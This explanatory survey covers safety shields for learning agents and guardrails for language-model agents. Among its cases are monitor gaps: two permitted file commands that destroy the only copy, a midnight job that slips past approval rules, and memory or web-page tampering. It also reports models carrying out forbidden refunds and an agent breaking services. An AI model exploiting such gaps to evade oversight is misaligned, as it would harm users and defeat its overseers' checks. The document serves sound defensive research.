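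Each statistical estimate uses up part of a safety budget, the total probability that some bound is wrong. When the budget runs out, the bounds stop improving, but the shield keeps using the existing ones. The agent may choose measurements by where and when it took them, but not by their values, because it could then keep only the readings that make the slope look harmless. For the same reason, it can't reuse a measurement in a later control cycle.

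Feng, Zhu and colleagues prove that if a run starts safe and has a total budget of $\varepsilon$, it stays safe throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, however long it lasts. In simulation, no shielded agent crashed during or after training. The table compares the adaptive shield with a version that never updates its bounds.

| Task | Training crashes without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with adaptive shield | Return with fixed bounds |
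|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train going up and down one hill | 111 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on irregular tracks, low noise | 103 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on regular tracks, high noise | 94 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot crossing a river at night | 326 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 987 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The benefit of adapting is clearest in the river task, where the robot doesn't know where the bridge is and can see it only from nearby with its lamp on. The robot never learned to cross with fixed bounds, but with the adaptive shield it learned to approach the river, switch on the lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge. Shielding added at most 15% to training time in all the tasks.

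The guarantee requires the real system to match the model for some value of the unknowns, and the sensor noise to match its stated distribution. The shield for varying slopes treats the train's braking power as known, so the proof would not hold if ice on the rails reduced it. The fan in Fisac and colleagues' experiment was a similar departure from the model. Their check detected it but gave no guarantee for the rest of the flight. A designer who can list the likely unknowns gets more from a parametric proof, and could add a model monitor for any unknowns not on the list.

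### Outside the safe set

A system that has left the computed safe set may still be safe, because the set may have been too cautious. In the second flight by Fisac and colleagues, the quadrotor flew outside its first safe set but never outside the final one, which was computed from the most data.

If the system has left the true safe set, no controller can guarantee avoiding failure, but the choice of action still matters. A car 35 metres from a wall at 20 m/s can't stop in time if it brakes at 5 m/s². With full braking it hits the wall at about 7 m/s, with an eighth of the energy it would have without braking. If the driver has underestimated the brakes or the distance, the car may stop in time. A shield that stores only a list of safe states and actions can't make this choice, because the list doesn't cover states outside the safe set. A filter with a value function can keep applying the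 control that raises $V$ fastest, as Fisac and colleagues' filter does.

Feng, Zhu and colleagues' proof guarantees a permitted action only in states inside the proved region, so the designer has to add an emergency rule for other states. Under any such rule, the guarantee does not hold until the system returns to a state where the proof applies and the model is accurate again.

### When the agent can't see the full state

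A correct model isn't enough for a shield to identify a safe action if the current state is uncertain. Suppose fog hides which of two cells a drone is in. In one cell only flying east is safe, and in the other only flying west. Both cells belong to the safe set, but no action is safe in both. The shield therefore has to keep the drone out of situations where it could be in either cell.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, build a shield that tracks the set $B$ of all states the agent could be in. After action $a$ and observation $z$, the new set is

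$$B' = \{\, s' : s' \text{ can follow some } s \in B \text{ under } a, \text{ and } s' \text{ can produce } z \,\}.$$

The shield permits an action only if, after every observation that could follow, the agent still has a strategy that is safe for all the states it might then be in. This is the safety game played on sets of states. A model with $n$ states has $2^n-1$ non-empty sets, too many to list for a task with thousands of states. Carr and colleagues, who had one task with 4,232 states, used a logical solver to find a collection of safe sets without listing every set. This took at most a few minutes per task.

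The shield doesn't need any probabilities. To rule out failure, it needs a model that includes every transition that can happen, and extra transitions only make it more cautious. If the agent must also reach a goal, the model must include exactly the real transitions, because an extra one could add an escape route that doesn't exist. The agent eventually reaches the goal if it keeps trying every permitted action, but there is no limit on how long this takes. In both cases, the designer must know which observations each state can produce.

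Carr and colleagues tested the shield in six grid worlds, with tasks such as avoiding moving robots or crossing a maze with an uncertain position. The table gives the average number of safety violations per 5,000-episode experiment for a simple policy-gradient method, counting at most one violation per episode.

| Use of the shield | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
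| None | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Always on | 0 | 0 |
| Switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Phasing out the shield means slowly reducing the probability that it acts to zero, so the agent occasionally receives the penalty for an unsafe choice. This prevented almost all the violations that followed a sudden switch-off. Five violations remained, which is too many if a single failure is unacceptable.

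Some agents received the set of possible states as an extra input but had no shield. They often learned faster than agents that saw only the raw observations, but they still made unsafe choices, because this input doesn't show what an action will lead to. The shield helped most in the maze. An agent moving at random crashed there after about 12 steps, while a shielded one reached the exit after about 47. In a task where the agent had to escape a faster robot, the shield made little difference to the reward because it rarely had to block anything. When it did block an action, the agent could often scan the whole grid to find the robot, which reduced the set of possible states and made more actions safe.

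The guarantee is as strong as that of a fully informed shield if the model and the list of possible observations are correct. However, the shield gives a very unlikely state as much weight as a likely one. If a position sensor can be wrong by any distance, the set of possible states never shrinks, and the shield may have to block everything. A designer can ignore the largest errors, but the guarantee then holds only with the probability that such errors don't occur.

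### Camera images and learned states

Nobody can list all the images that each state might produce for a robot that observes through a camera. Recent work therefore lets a neural network learn the state as well. A latent world model compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how they change after an action. Another network can estimate from the latent state how close the robot is to failure. The methods from earlier sections, such as computing a value function or testing a planned escape, can then run on latent states instead of positions and speeds.

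A learned latent model can fail in ways that a hand-written model can't. The compression may discard a detail that matters, such as whether a floor is wet or dry. The predictions may drift from what the camera would later show, or the network that recognises failures may miss one. A proof about the latent model covers none of these errors unless someone bounds them separately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that existing shields on learned latent representations generally lack guarantees that hold for a finite amount of data.

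*Pixels to Proofs* (2026) aims for probabilistic safety by combining a latent world model with robust predictive control and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound future ones. In the basic method, an engineer collects prediction errors from, say, 99 separate runs and sorts them by size. The error in a new run of the same kind then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding the 95th smallest. A robust controller can use that 95th smallest error as the minimum distance between its plans and predicted failure.

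The bound depends on new runs being of the same kind as the earlier ones. A filter changes where the robot goes, and a learning agent changes its behaviour from week to week, so errors collected earlier may not represent later runs. The bound also concerns the average over new runs, so it may not hold in a particular corridor where the camera faces the sun. To turn it into a guarantee about collisions, the engineer still has to show that a safe latent state corresponds to a safe robot, which requires knowing the true state in at least some of the runs.

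## Shields for large systems and for several agents

Even with a correct model and perfect sensors, a designer may be unable to compute a shield because the model has too many states. The backward algorithm for safety games takes time proportional to the size of the model, and each added object multiplies that size.

### How the states multiply

One robot on a grid of 100 cells has 100 possible positions. Two robots have $100 \times 100 = 10{,}000$ combinations of positions, because each position of the first can occur with any position of the second. Ten robots have $100^{10} = 10^{20}$, and forbidding robots from sharing a cell only lowers this to about $6 \times 10^{19}$. A computer that processed a billion states per second would need about 3,200 years to go through all $10^{20}$ once.

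Other features multiply the number of states in the same way. Giving each of the ten robots a battery with ten charge levels multiplies it by $10^{10}$. If each robot can stay still or move in one of four directions, every state also has $5^{10}$, or almost ten million, joint actions.

### Leaving out what doesn't affect safety

Suppose a drone's full model has 100 cells, 100 possible destinations and 20 temperature levels, which makes 200,000 states. If only the cell matters for collisions, the shield's model needs just 100 states, one for each cell, while the learner can still use the full model.

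This does no harm if the designer is right about what matters. But if cold weather drains the battery and the drone must never run out of power, a shield that ignores temperature could let it fly too far. The designer could instead assume the coldest weather at all times, which is safe but shortens every flight.

In their 2025 overview, Könighofer and colleagues say that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, citing the probabilistic shields of Jansen and colleagues. They add that real applications may need far more states. Five robots on the 100-cell grid already have ten billion joint positions.

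### Computing the shield for the next decision only

A shield computed in advance covers many states that the agent never reaches. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) instead compute the shield while the agent is moving. Their method suits an agent that makes decisions only at certain points, such as a robot that enters a corridor and can't choose again until the next crossing.

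When the robot enters the corridor, the program works out every situation the robot might face at the far end, given everything the other agents could do in the meantime. It computes the risk of each choice available there, as other probabilistic shields do, and when the robot arrives, it blocks the choices that are too risky. If another agent commits to a route before then, the program can repeat the calculation with fewer possibilities.

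They tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which each player steers a snake through corridors to collect apples and must not hit the other snake or itself. Looking 17 steps ahead took less than a second in the slowest case. Looking 20 steps ahead took up to about three seconds, and with close to 30 steps the slowest cases took minutes. Jansen and colleagues' shield for a similar game with four opponents looked 10 steps ahead and took about six hours to compute in advance, even though the program analysed one opponent at a time and combined the results during play.

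The online method therefore works for large maps but not for long horizons, because computation time grows exponentially with the number of steps. Each extra opponent still multiplies the computation. Computation time also has no upper limit, so the agent must be able to wait, as a delivery robot can at a crossing.

In one experiment, the reward encouraged the agent to cut off the other snake, a dangerous manoeuvre. The table shows how many of 1,000 games each trained agent won. Each percentage is the highest collision risk the shield allowed during training, and "penalties" means the agent lost reward for each action the shield blocked. The shield in the test had a limit of 1%.

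| Training | Wins without shield in the test | Wins with shield in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Shield, 1% | 698 | 906 |
| Shield, 1%, with penalties | 776 | 919 |
| Shield, 50%, with penalties | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, all four agents did about equally well, whether or not they had trained with one. With the shield off, the agents that had trained with one did clearly worse. Penalties only partly reduced this dependence on the shield, whereas they removed most of it in Yang and colleagues' robot simulation. Könighofer and colleagues suggest that a penalty for an action taken well before a possible collision makes it harder for the agent to learn what the danger is.

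### Looking five steps ahead in Atari games

There is no convenient model of an Atari game's rules, which are hidden inside the program that emulates the console, but a shield can use that emulator to try out actions before the agent takes them. *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2021) describes such a shield. It first simulates what the agent would do over the next few steps. If that breaks no safety rule, the agent's action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield searches other sequences of actions and, among the actions that can begin a safe sequence, picks the one the agent ranks highest. If it finds no safe sequence, it lets the original action through.

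With 18 possible actions, there are up to $18^5$, or about 1.9 million, five-step sequences. The search is usually much shorter because most states have a safe sequence that is easy to find.

The full paper covers 43 properties in 30 games. Some are simple, such as not overheating the gun in *Assault*, and some are very demanding, such as scoring a strike with every throw in *Bowling*. Giacobbe and colleagues tested seven trained agents without a shield, with 30 runs for each property. Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property were safe in every run, and 24 of the properties were not fully satisfied by any agent.

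With a five-step shield added, two agents, DQN and IQN, satisfied all the "shallow" properties, meaning those that an agent can always satisfy by acting correctly within the last ten frames. But in every run, DQN still violated 26 of the 43 properties and IQN violated 21. In *Bowling*, for example, the ball misses the pins hundreds of frames after the throw, so a five-step search finds the problem far too late. The agents' average reward was only marginally higher with the shield than without it.

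A longer search would catch more violations, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of steps. The search also can't guarantee that a safe five-step sequence will be followed by a safe sixth step. The backup check described earlier avoids this problem by requiring the simulated path to end in a permanently safe state. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) replaces the emulator with a learned model and uses learned estimates of future violations to look beyond the simulated steps, but its guarantees are only approximate.

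### Dividing continuous space into cells

Hybrid systems combine continuous motion with discrete switches, such as a heater turning on and off. For these systems, Könighofer and colleagues point to an approach by Brorholt and colleagues that uses discretisation, which divides the continuous space into cells. These cells, like the water tank's one-litre bands, serve as the states of a safety game.

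Grouping states into cells makes the shield more cautious than some states require. For the car that can brake at 5 m/s², one cell might cover distances from 43 to 44 metres and speeds from 20 to 21 m/s. A car 44 metres from the wall at 20 m/s needs only 40 metres to stop, but a car 43 metres away at 21 m/s needs 44.1 metres and will crash. Both are in the same cell, so the shield has to treat the whole cell as unsafe.

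Smaller cells waste less space, but their number grows exponentially with the number of variables, as with the grids in reachability analysis. The designer also has to find every cell that the system could enter next from each cell. If the program simulates the motion from only a few sample points in each cell, it may miss a dangerous outcome, so the safety proof for the game no longer applies to the real system.

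### Two robots in a corridor

When several agents learn at once, whether one agent's action is safe can depend on what the others do at the same moment. For example, suppose robot A is in cell 2 of a six-cell corridor and robot B is in cell 4, and each can move left, move right or stay. A can safely move right into cell 3 if B stays, and B can safely move left into cell 3 if A stays. Of the nine possible joint moves, only the one in which both enter cell 3 causes a collision.

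*Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2021) compares two designs. The first is a central shield, which checks the choices of all the robots as a single joint action. If the action is unsafe, the shield changes the choices of as few robots as possible. In the corridor, it can let A move and make B stay.

The second design divides the map into parts, each with its own shield. Suppose one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. To move from cell 4 to cell 3, B needs the second shield's permission to leave and the first shield's permission to join. Because A is moving into cell 3, the first shield rejects B's request, and B stays in cell 4.

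The third design needs no communication. Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2022), in *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, split a central shield into a list of allowed actions for each robot, so that every combination of listed actions is safe. The algorithm starts with a safe joint action, here "both stay", and adds individual actions one at a time. It can add "left" and "right" for A, then "right" for B. It can't add "left" for B, because A might move right at the same time. If the algorithm had started with B's actions, B would have had the right of way.

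| Design | What happens if A chooses right and B chooses left | Joint moves allowed in this position | Communication during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central shield | the shield changes one of the moves | 8 of 9 | between all robots and one shield |
| One shield per part of the map | the first shield refuses B's entry | 8 of 9 | between robots and nearby shields, and between shields |
| Separate lists | B doesn't have "left" on its list | 6 of 9 | none |

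The separate lists rule out two harmless joint moves, in which B moves left while A stays or moves left, because neither robot knows what the other has chosen.

### What each design gives up

The central shield is the most permissive, but its model contains the positions of all the robots. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues couldn't compute a central shield for more than two robots on their grid maps.

Dividing the map keeps each calculation small. In tests on four maps with two robots, central and divided shields both prevented every collision. Robots with the divided shields took slightly more steps to reach their goals on all four maps, and on one map they earned about half as much reward (38 compared with 74). In two simulations with four agents, which were too large for a central shield, agents with divided shields never collided, while unshielded agents collided about 207 times in one simulation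 and 14,419 times in the other over 20,000 training episodes.

The delays arise at the borders. If a third robot in cell 5 wants to move into cell 4 just as B leaves it for cell 3, the second shield has to hold the third robot back, because the first shield might still block B's move. Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023), in *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, report that robots can get stuck at borders even when their moves would be safe. Their shields merge when robots come close. But according to *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*, the merged shields check only a fixed number of steps ahead, so they don't guarantee lasting safety. Dividing the map also saves little if many robots crowd into the same part.

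Separate lists remove the need for communication but not the state explosion, because the algorithm starts from a central shield, which must be computed first. In a poster about this work, Melcer (2024) reports no collisions during training or evaluation on grid worlds, including one where the robots had momentum. Without a shield, the robots collided thousands of times during training. In several tasks, the robots with separate lists performed about as well as they did with a central shield.

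The original method also assumed that all the robots observe the same information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) addresses the case where they observe different information. No algorithm can solve this kind of problem in general. The overview by Könighofer and colleagues notes that most verification problems for distributed systems are undecidable. *Learned Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also by Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, describes how to learn shields without a given model or safety specification, for cooperating agents that can see the full state.

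### Shields that rely on each other's promises

Engineers can avoid the central calculation if each agent's shield can rely on guarantees from the others. Brorholt, Larsen and Schilling show this with a line of cars in *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems*. Each car observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them, and once a second it chooses to brake, coast or accelerate. Every gap must stay above 0 and below 200 metres.

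Each car can have its own shield if that shield is computed on the assumption that the car behind will never hit it. Without this assumption, separate shields don't work, because a car in the middle can't stop the car behind from hitting it, and a damaged car can no longer control the gap to the car ahead. The shield of the car behind guarantees that the assumption holds. The last car has no car behind it and needs no assumption, so the proof can start there and move forward one car at a time without becoming circular.

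Computing separate shields took far less time than computing a central one. Brorholt and colleagues first tried to compute a central shield for three cars, two of them controlled, with a maximum gap of 200 metres. They stopped after 12 hours, when the calculation was less than 3% complete. With the same maximum gap, one car's shield took 6.5 seconds, and they could reuse it for every controlled car in a line of ten. When they reduced the maximum gap to 50 metres, the central shield took 78 minutes and the separate shields took 3 seconds.

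The cars also learned faster when they trained one after another, each with its shield. Their score was the sum of all gaps over 100 seconds, so lower is better. Shielded cars scored 26,435, compared with 71,871 for random driving. The best unshielded policy scored 16,854, but its cars drove so close together that they risked crashing.

The method has two limitations. An engineer has to find suitable guarantees by hand, which Brorholt and colleagues call an art. The guarantees must also follow an order in which no agent relies on a later one, which is impossible when two robots each depend on the other's cooperation.

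*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) lets agents' promises depend on each other by checking them all at once. A contract is a set of promises, one per agent. For each contract, an algorithm looks for a set of states in which every agent has at least one allowed action and every combination of allowed actions keeps all the promises and keeps the system inside the set. The contract is valid if the starting state belongs to this set and the promises together imply the overall safety rule. The proof uses the same induction as for a single shield, so it holds even when the promises depend on each other.

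In one test, two helpers each hold a door open by standing on a plate, and a runner must always have a way back until it reaches the goal. A shield that accounts for anything the helpers might do has to keep the runner away from the doors, which makes the task impossible. If the helpers are guaranteed to stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, the shield can let the runner through.

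The program searches for valid contracts before training starts. In the largest environments, it considered up to 12,001 candidates and found up to 390 valid ones. During training, it tries different contracts and increasingly picks those that earn the most reward. It switches only between episodes, so one valid contract applies throughout each episode. In three of the six test environments, no set of separate shields could enforce the chosen safety rule without contracts. In the other three, agents earned more reward with contracts than with ordinary separate shields, which brought them closer to the reward under central control.

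Checking a contract still requires a model of all the agents together and an automaton for each promise. Brorholt and colleagues' method avoids this joint model, which is why it could handle ten cars in seconds. Adalat and colleagues' method doesn't require a fixed order or a manual search for promises, but the number of states in its model still multiplies with every agent.

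## Shields for language-model agents and proposals for general AI

A language model becomes an agent when a program executes commands in the text it writes, for example to search a database, run code or send a payment, and returns the results to the model. Developers call the monitors around such agents guardrails. Many guardrails only classify requests and answers as acceptable or unacceptable, but some check each command before the program executes it, as a shield does.

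### What the parts of a shield become

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes language-model agents in terms of control theory. It defines failure by what happens in the world, not by the words the agent writes. If a shopping agent has to stay within a budget, for example, the failure margin is the budget minus the total in the cart. The agent observes the world only through text, such as the contents of a web page.

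| Part of the shield | Delivery drone | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | position on the grid | files, accounts and databases, plus the commands so far |
| Error state | collision | deleted database, payment to the wrong person, disclosure of private data |
| Model | possible effects of the wind | known effects of each tool, a simulator, or another language model's predictions |
| Substitute | a safe direction | a different command, a question to the user, or a refusal |

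Refusing is usually safe for a shopping agent, but an agent that stops steering a moving car can cause an accident.

### How two permitted commands destroy the only copy

Suppose a company asks an agent to tidy a file store with two folders, Contracts and Temp. The agent may move any file but may delete only those in Temp. It moves the only copy of lease.pdf from Contracts to Temp and later empties Temp. A filter that checks each command against the folder rules allows both steps, so the lease is lost.

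A sequence rule can prevent this. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives a rule of the right form, which requires approval for an object before any irreversible action on that same object. Under this rule, the monitor lets the agent move the lease but blocks the deletion until someone approves it. The monitor must track the file itself because moving it changes its path.

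If the rule required an earlier backup instead of an approval, the agent could copy the lease, delete the copy and then delete the original. The monitor therefore has to check whether another copy exists now. Once the state includes the number of copies, a filter that looks at one command at a time is enough. Adding a memory of recent switches similarly turned the water tank's valve rule into a rule about states.

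Now suppose a scheduled job empties Temp at midnight and the agent can't stop it. If the agent moves the lease into Temp just before midnight and then finishes, it never issues a deletion, so neither the approval rule nor the check on copies intervenes. A shield that works backwards from the loss of the file would block the move or make sure the agent moves the lease back in time, but only if its model includes the midnight job.

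### Checking one action at a time

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules with a trigger, a check and an enforcement action. One rule applies before a bank transfer, checks whether the recipient is outside the user's family and, if so, requires the user's confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, run a fixed action or prompt the language model to reconsider.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two categories, but those programs turned out not to contain the flaw the instructions had asked for. Excluding those 58 programs, the rules flagged 91%. Wang and colleagues judged about one in six of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The test had no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't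 show how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

In simulated household tasks, the unrestricted agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions in any one category. With the rules in place, it carried out none, and its success rate on safe tasks fell from 59% to 54%. One rule stops the agent from pouring water onto a laptop. It intervenes only at the final step, after the agent has filled a mug and found the laptop, which is early enough because the agent can still put the mug down.

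Evaluating the conditions took less than 3 milliseconds on average, compared with about 25 seconds for a coding run, though waiting for a user's confirmation takes longer. Wang and colleagues also had a language model write the rules. The generated rules caught 87% of the risky code, but some protected only the files named in the examples, and one banned all pouring, including onto a houseplant.

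### Proving that an agent follows sequence rules

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, which enforces rules about the order of commands. In one example, a customer-service agent must identify the customer before it opens an order $o$:

$$\forall t:\ \text{open}_t(o) \Rightarrow \exists t' < t:\ \text{identify}_{t'} = \text{owner}(o).$$

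Agent-C records every command with its inputs and results. When the language model writes a new command, Agent-C adds it to the record and uses a logic solver to check whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules. If none could, the record is a bad prefix, so Agent-C discards the command and has the model write another. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it records an error message instead.

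Kamath and colleagues proved that every command Agent-C lets through keeps the record compliant. But the solver only has to find one continuation that would satisfy the rules, whereas a shield computed from a safety game needs a strategy that works whatever the environment does. The difference matters for a rule such as "close every file you open", because the solver lets the agent open a file if the agent could close it later, even though the closing command might fail. It doesn't matter for the identification rule, because the agent can always comply by doing nothing.

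The proof also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. In a shared file store, a colleague could delete the second copy of the lease just after Agent-C checked that it existed.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 simulated retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task counted as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Language model and tasks | Guardrail | Runs that followed the rules | Tasks completed |
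|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | none | 37.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | none | 93.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | none | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, airline | Agent-C | 100% | 42.8% |

In 17 further retail tests, a simulated customer tried to get something the rules forbade, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29% of these tests without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. On ordinary tasks with Qwen3-32B, Agent-C raised the average time per task from 333 to 480 seconds.

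The proof predicts the 100% figures, so they mainly confirm that the software works as designed. They aren't evidence that the rules cover every way to harm a customer.

### Weighted rules from policy documents

Company policies are often long documents that nobody has translated into logic. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract rules from such documents, write them in temporal logic, split up vague ones and merge duplicates. Some of the rules are wrong, so training gives each rule $r$ a weight $\theta_r$.

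When a web agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. It uses language models and other tools to decide whether each condition in the rules is true, and then scores two possibilities, acting and not acting:

$$P \propto \exp\Big(\sum_{r\ \text{satisfied}} \theta_r\Big).$$

ShieldAgent allows an action if $P(\text{act}) - P(\text{not act})$ is at least a threshold $\epsilon$. Several rules that favour acting can therefore outweigh one that forbids it. Chen, Kang and Li took the idea from barrier functions. However, fallible models supply the truth values, so the comparison can't guarantee the agent stays in a safe set.

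ShieldAgent was tested on recorded runs of web agents, including runs in which an attacker had tampered with the agent's memory or a web page. It classified 90% to 92% of the runs correctly and raised false alarms on 4% to 6% of the safe ones. It took over 30 seconds per run. GPT-4o, when given the whole policy and asked for a verdict, took about 6 seconds and was right about 75% of the time.

ShieldAgent was less effective when it supervised a live agent. Among the shopping tasks the agent completed, the share that complied with policy rose from 47% to 65%. On the software platform GitLab, it rose from 23% to 51%, so about half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

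### Predicting what a command will lead to

Some actions cause harm only later. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes a computer's main Python version to get a project running. The project works, but critical services that depend on the old version break. The method uses a language model to predict the immediate and long-term effects of each proposed action and to list the policies those effects would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation and has to propose a different action. The paper reports safety rates above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

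Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, tested this kind of guardrail on four newer models and got mixed results. When the predictions could block actions, rule-following in digital workflows improved for all four, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for one model, from 20% to 33%, but fell for the other three. The agents used about six times as many tokens in the digital tasks and three times as many in the household tasks. When the agents could ignore the predictions, rule-following in the digital tasks fell for two of the four models.

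The predictions were less reliable for events further in the future. Some of the safety gain remained after Zhao, Liu and colleagues deliberately corrupted the predictions, so part of it may come simply from making the agent stop and reconsider.

Pandya and colleagues instead trained a guardrail on outcomes in a simulator. A small language model learned to estimate how close the agent would come to failure, the quantity used in reachability analysis, and to choose recovery actions. In one test, it steered a car among obstacles using only a text description of the scene and reached the goal safely in 77% of runs, compared with 85% for a controller that knew the exact state and 40% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

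The learned guardrail also served as a shield around other language models. It brought the car to the goal more often than a monitor that checked only whether the next step would cause a crash. Pairing that monitor with a good recovery policy barely helped, because its warnings came too late for the car to steer away. But the learned guardrail overestimated its own ability to recover. It had classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions after which its recovery policy failed.

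A guardrail's substitute can also be advice. In another test, the guardrail told a simulated human driver what to do, and the share of runs ending in failure fell from 55% to 25%. With a driver who listened only to urgent advice, it fell from 68% to 57%. Pandya and colleagues had given the guardrail the correct manoeuvre, so the test measured only how well it could persuade the driver.

The training requires a simulator that reports whether a run ended in harm. Such simulators exist for driving, but Pandya and colleagues say that many other tasks for language-model agents lack one.

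### Steering text away from harmful endings

Harm can also lie in the text itself. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat writing as motion through a space of numbers. The state $z_t$ is the list of numbers that one layer of the language model computes for the latest token. A classifier trained on tweets estimates the probability $c$ that the text so far is offensive, and the margin is $\ell = 0.5 - c$. A second network learns the lowest margin still to come if the model continues undisturbed:

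$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \ge t} \ell(z_\tau).$$

When $V$ falls to a chosen threshold, the filter tries small random changes to $z_t$ and keeps the one with the highest $V$. A negative $V$ here means only that the text will become offensive without intervention, whereas in the earlier reachability problems it meant that no intervention could guarantee safety.

Karnik and Bansal tested five language models on prompts that normally led to offensive answers. With steering, between 54% and 85% of the answers were inoffensive, depending on the model. For most of the models, however, the steered answers were less closely related to the prompts than answers produced by two earlier steering methods. One answer continued a sentence about feelings by asking how it would feel to be "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm". The monitor for the Llama2-7b model flagged 98% of the offensive answers and a quarter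 of the harmless ones.

The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results, so the filter may have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. The classifier also detects only offensive language, so a politely worded answer with dangerous instructions could pass.

Barrier functions can provide stronger mathematical guarantees. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter keeps the model's internal state at least a set distance from the region that a classifier marks as toxic, if the state starts far enough away and certain conditions hold. But the proof concerns the classifier's boundary, which may not match what readers find harmful. The guarantees in *BarrierSteer* (2026) likewise hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended property.

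### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a framework for giving AI systems in general a quantitative safety guarantee. It has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states what the system must or must not bring about;
- a verifier, which shows that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model, for instance with a proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

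Alshiekh and colleagues' shield for the water tank fits this description. Its abstraction is the world model, its rules about water levels and the valve are the specification, and the backward algorithm is the verifier. The file store would also be manageable. The model would cover what each command does, the midnight job and other users' actions, and the specification would require at least one copy of every contract.

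The main objection is that nobody has an adequate model for a general assistant. If an agent sends an email, the consequences depend on what the recipient does next. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model doesn't have to be complete. It has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and where it is uncertain it should, if feasible, allow for more outcomes than can really happen. Allowing for extra outcomes keeps the guarantee valid, but it can make the system useless. If the model allows the recipient to do anything at all, every email could lead to disaster, so the agent can't send any.

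The objection is therefore strongest for open-ended tasks. The framework needs a model broad enough to include the real dangers and narrow enough to permit useful work. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal, but notes that they "remain challenging to construct". *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) reviews evidence that errors in observation, memory, evaluation or execution can lead to unsafe decisions even when predictions are good.

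Harm is at least as hard to specify. "Keep one copy of every contract" is precise, but nobody has a formal definition of "don't harm the customer". When designers are unsure which specification is right, the framework allows them to use a set of specifications or a probability distribution over them. However, a set protects only against harms that at least one specification in it forbids, and a distribution requires someone to decide how likely each specification is to be right.

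The verifier faces the scaling problem described in the previous section. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), model checking suffers from state explosion on tasks of realistic size, while verification assisted by language models scales better but isn't formally sound. The survey describes run-time monitors such as AgentSpec and Agent-C as the most practical option, but says their guarantees cover only one step or a short horizon.

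One way to reduce the problem is to verify only some of an AI system's abilities. The *Singapore Consensus* suggests extracting knowledge from a trained system and turning it into verified code. It compares this to a physicist who can write a program for steering a rocket but not one for recognising their mother's face. Engineers could then prove properties of the steering program, but not of the ability to recognise faces.

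Another approach is to have the agent learn its world model in a form that a verifier can analyse. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes this and cites earlier work in which researchers could measure how far a learned model differed from the real environment. A designer could use that measurement to set a safety margin, but an agent that had learned its model of the file store only during office hours would have no data about the job that empties Temp at midnight.
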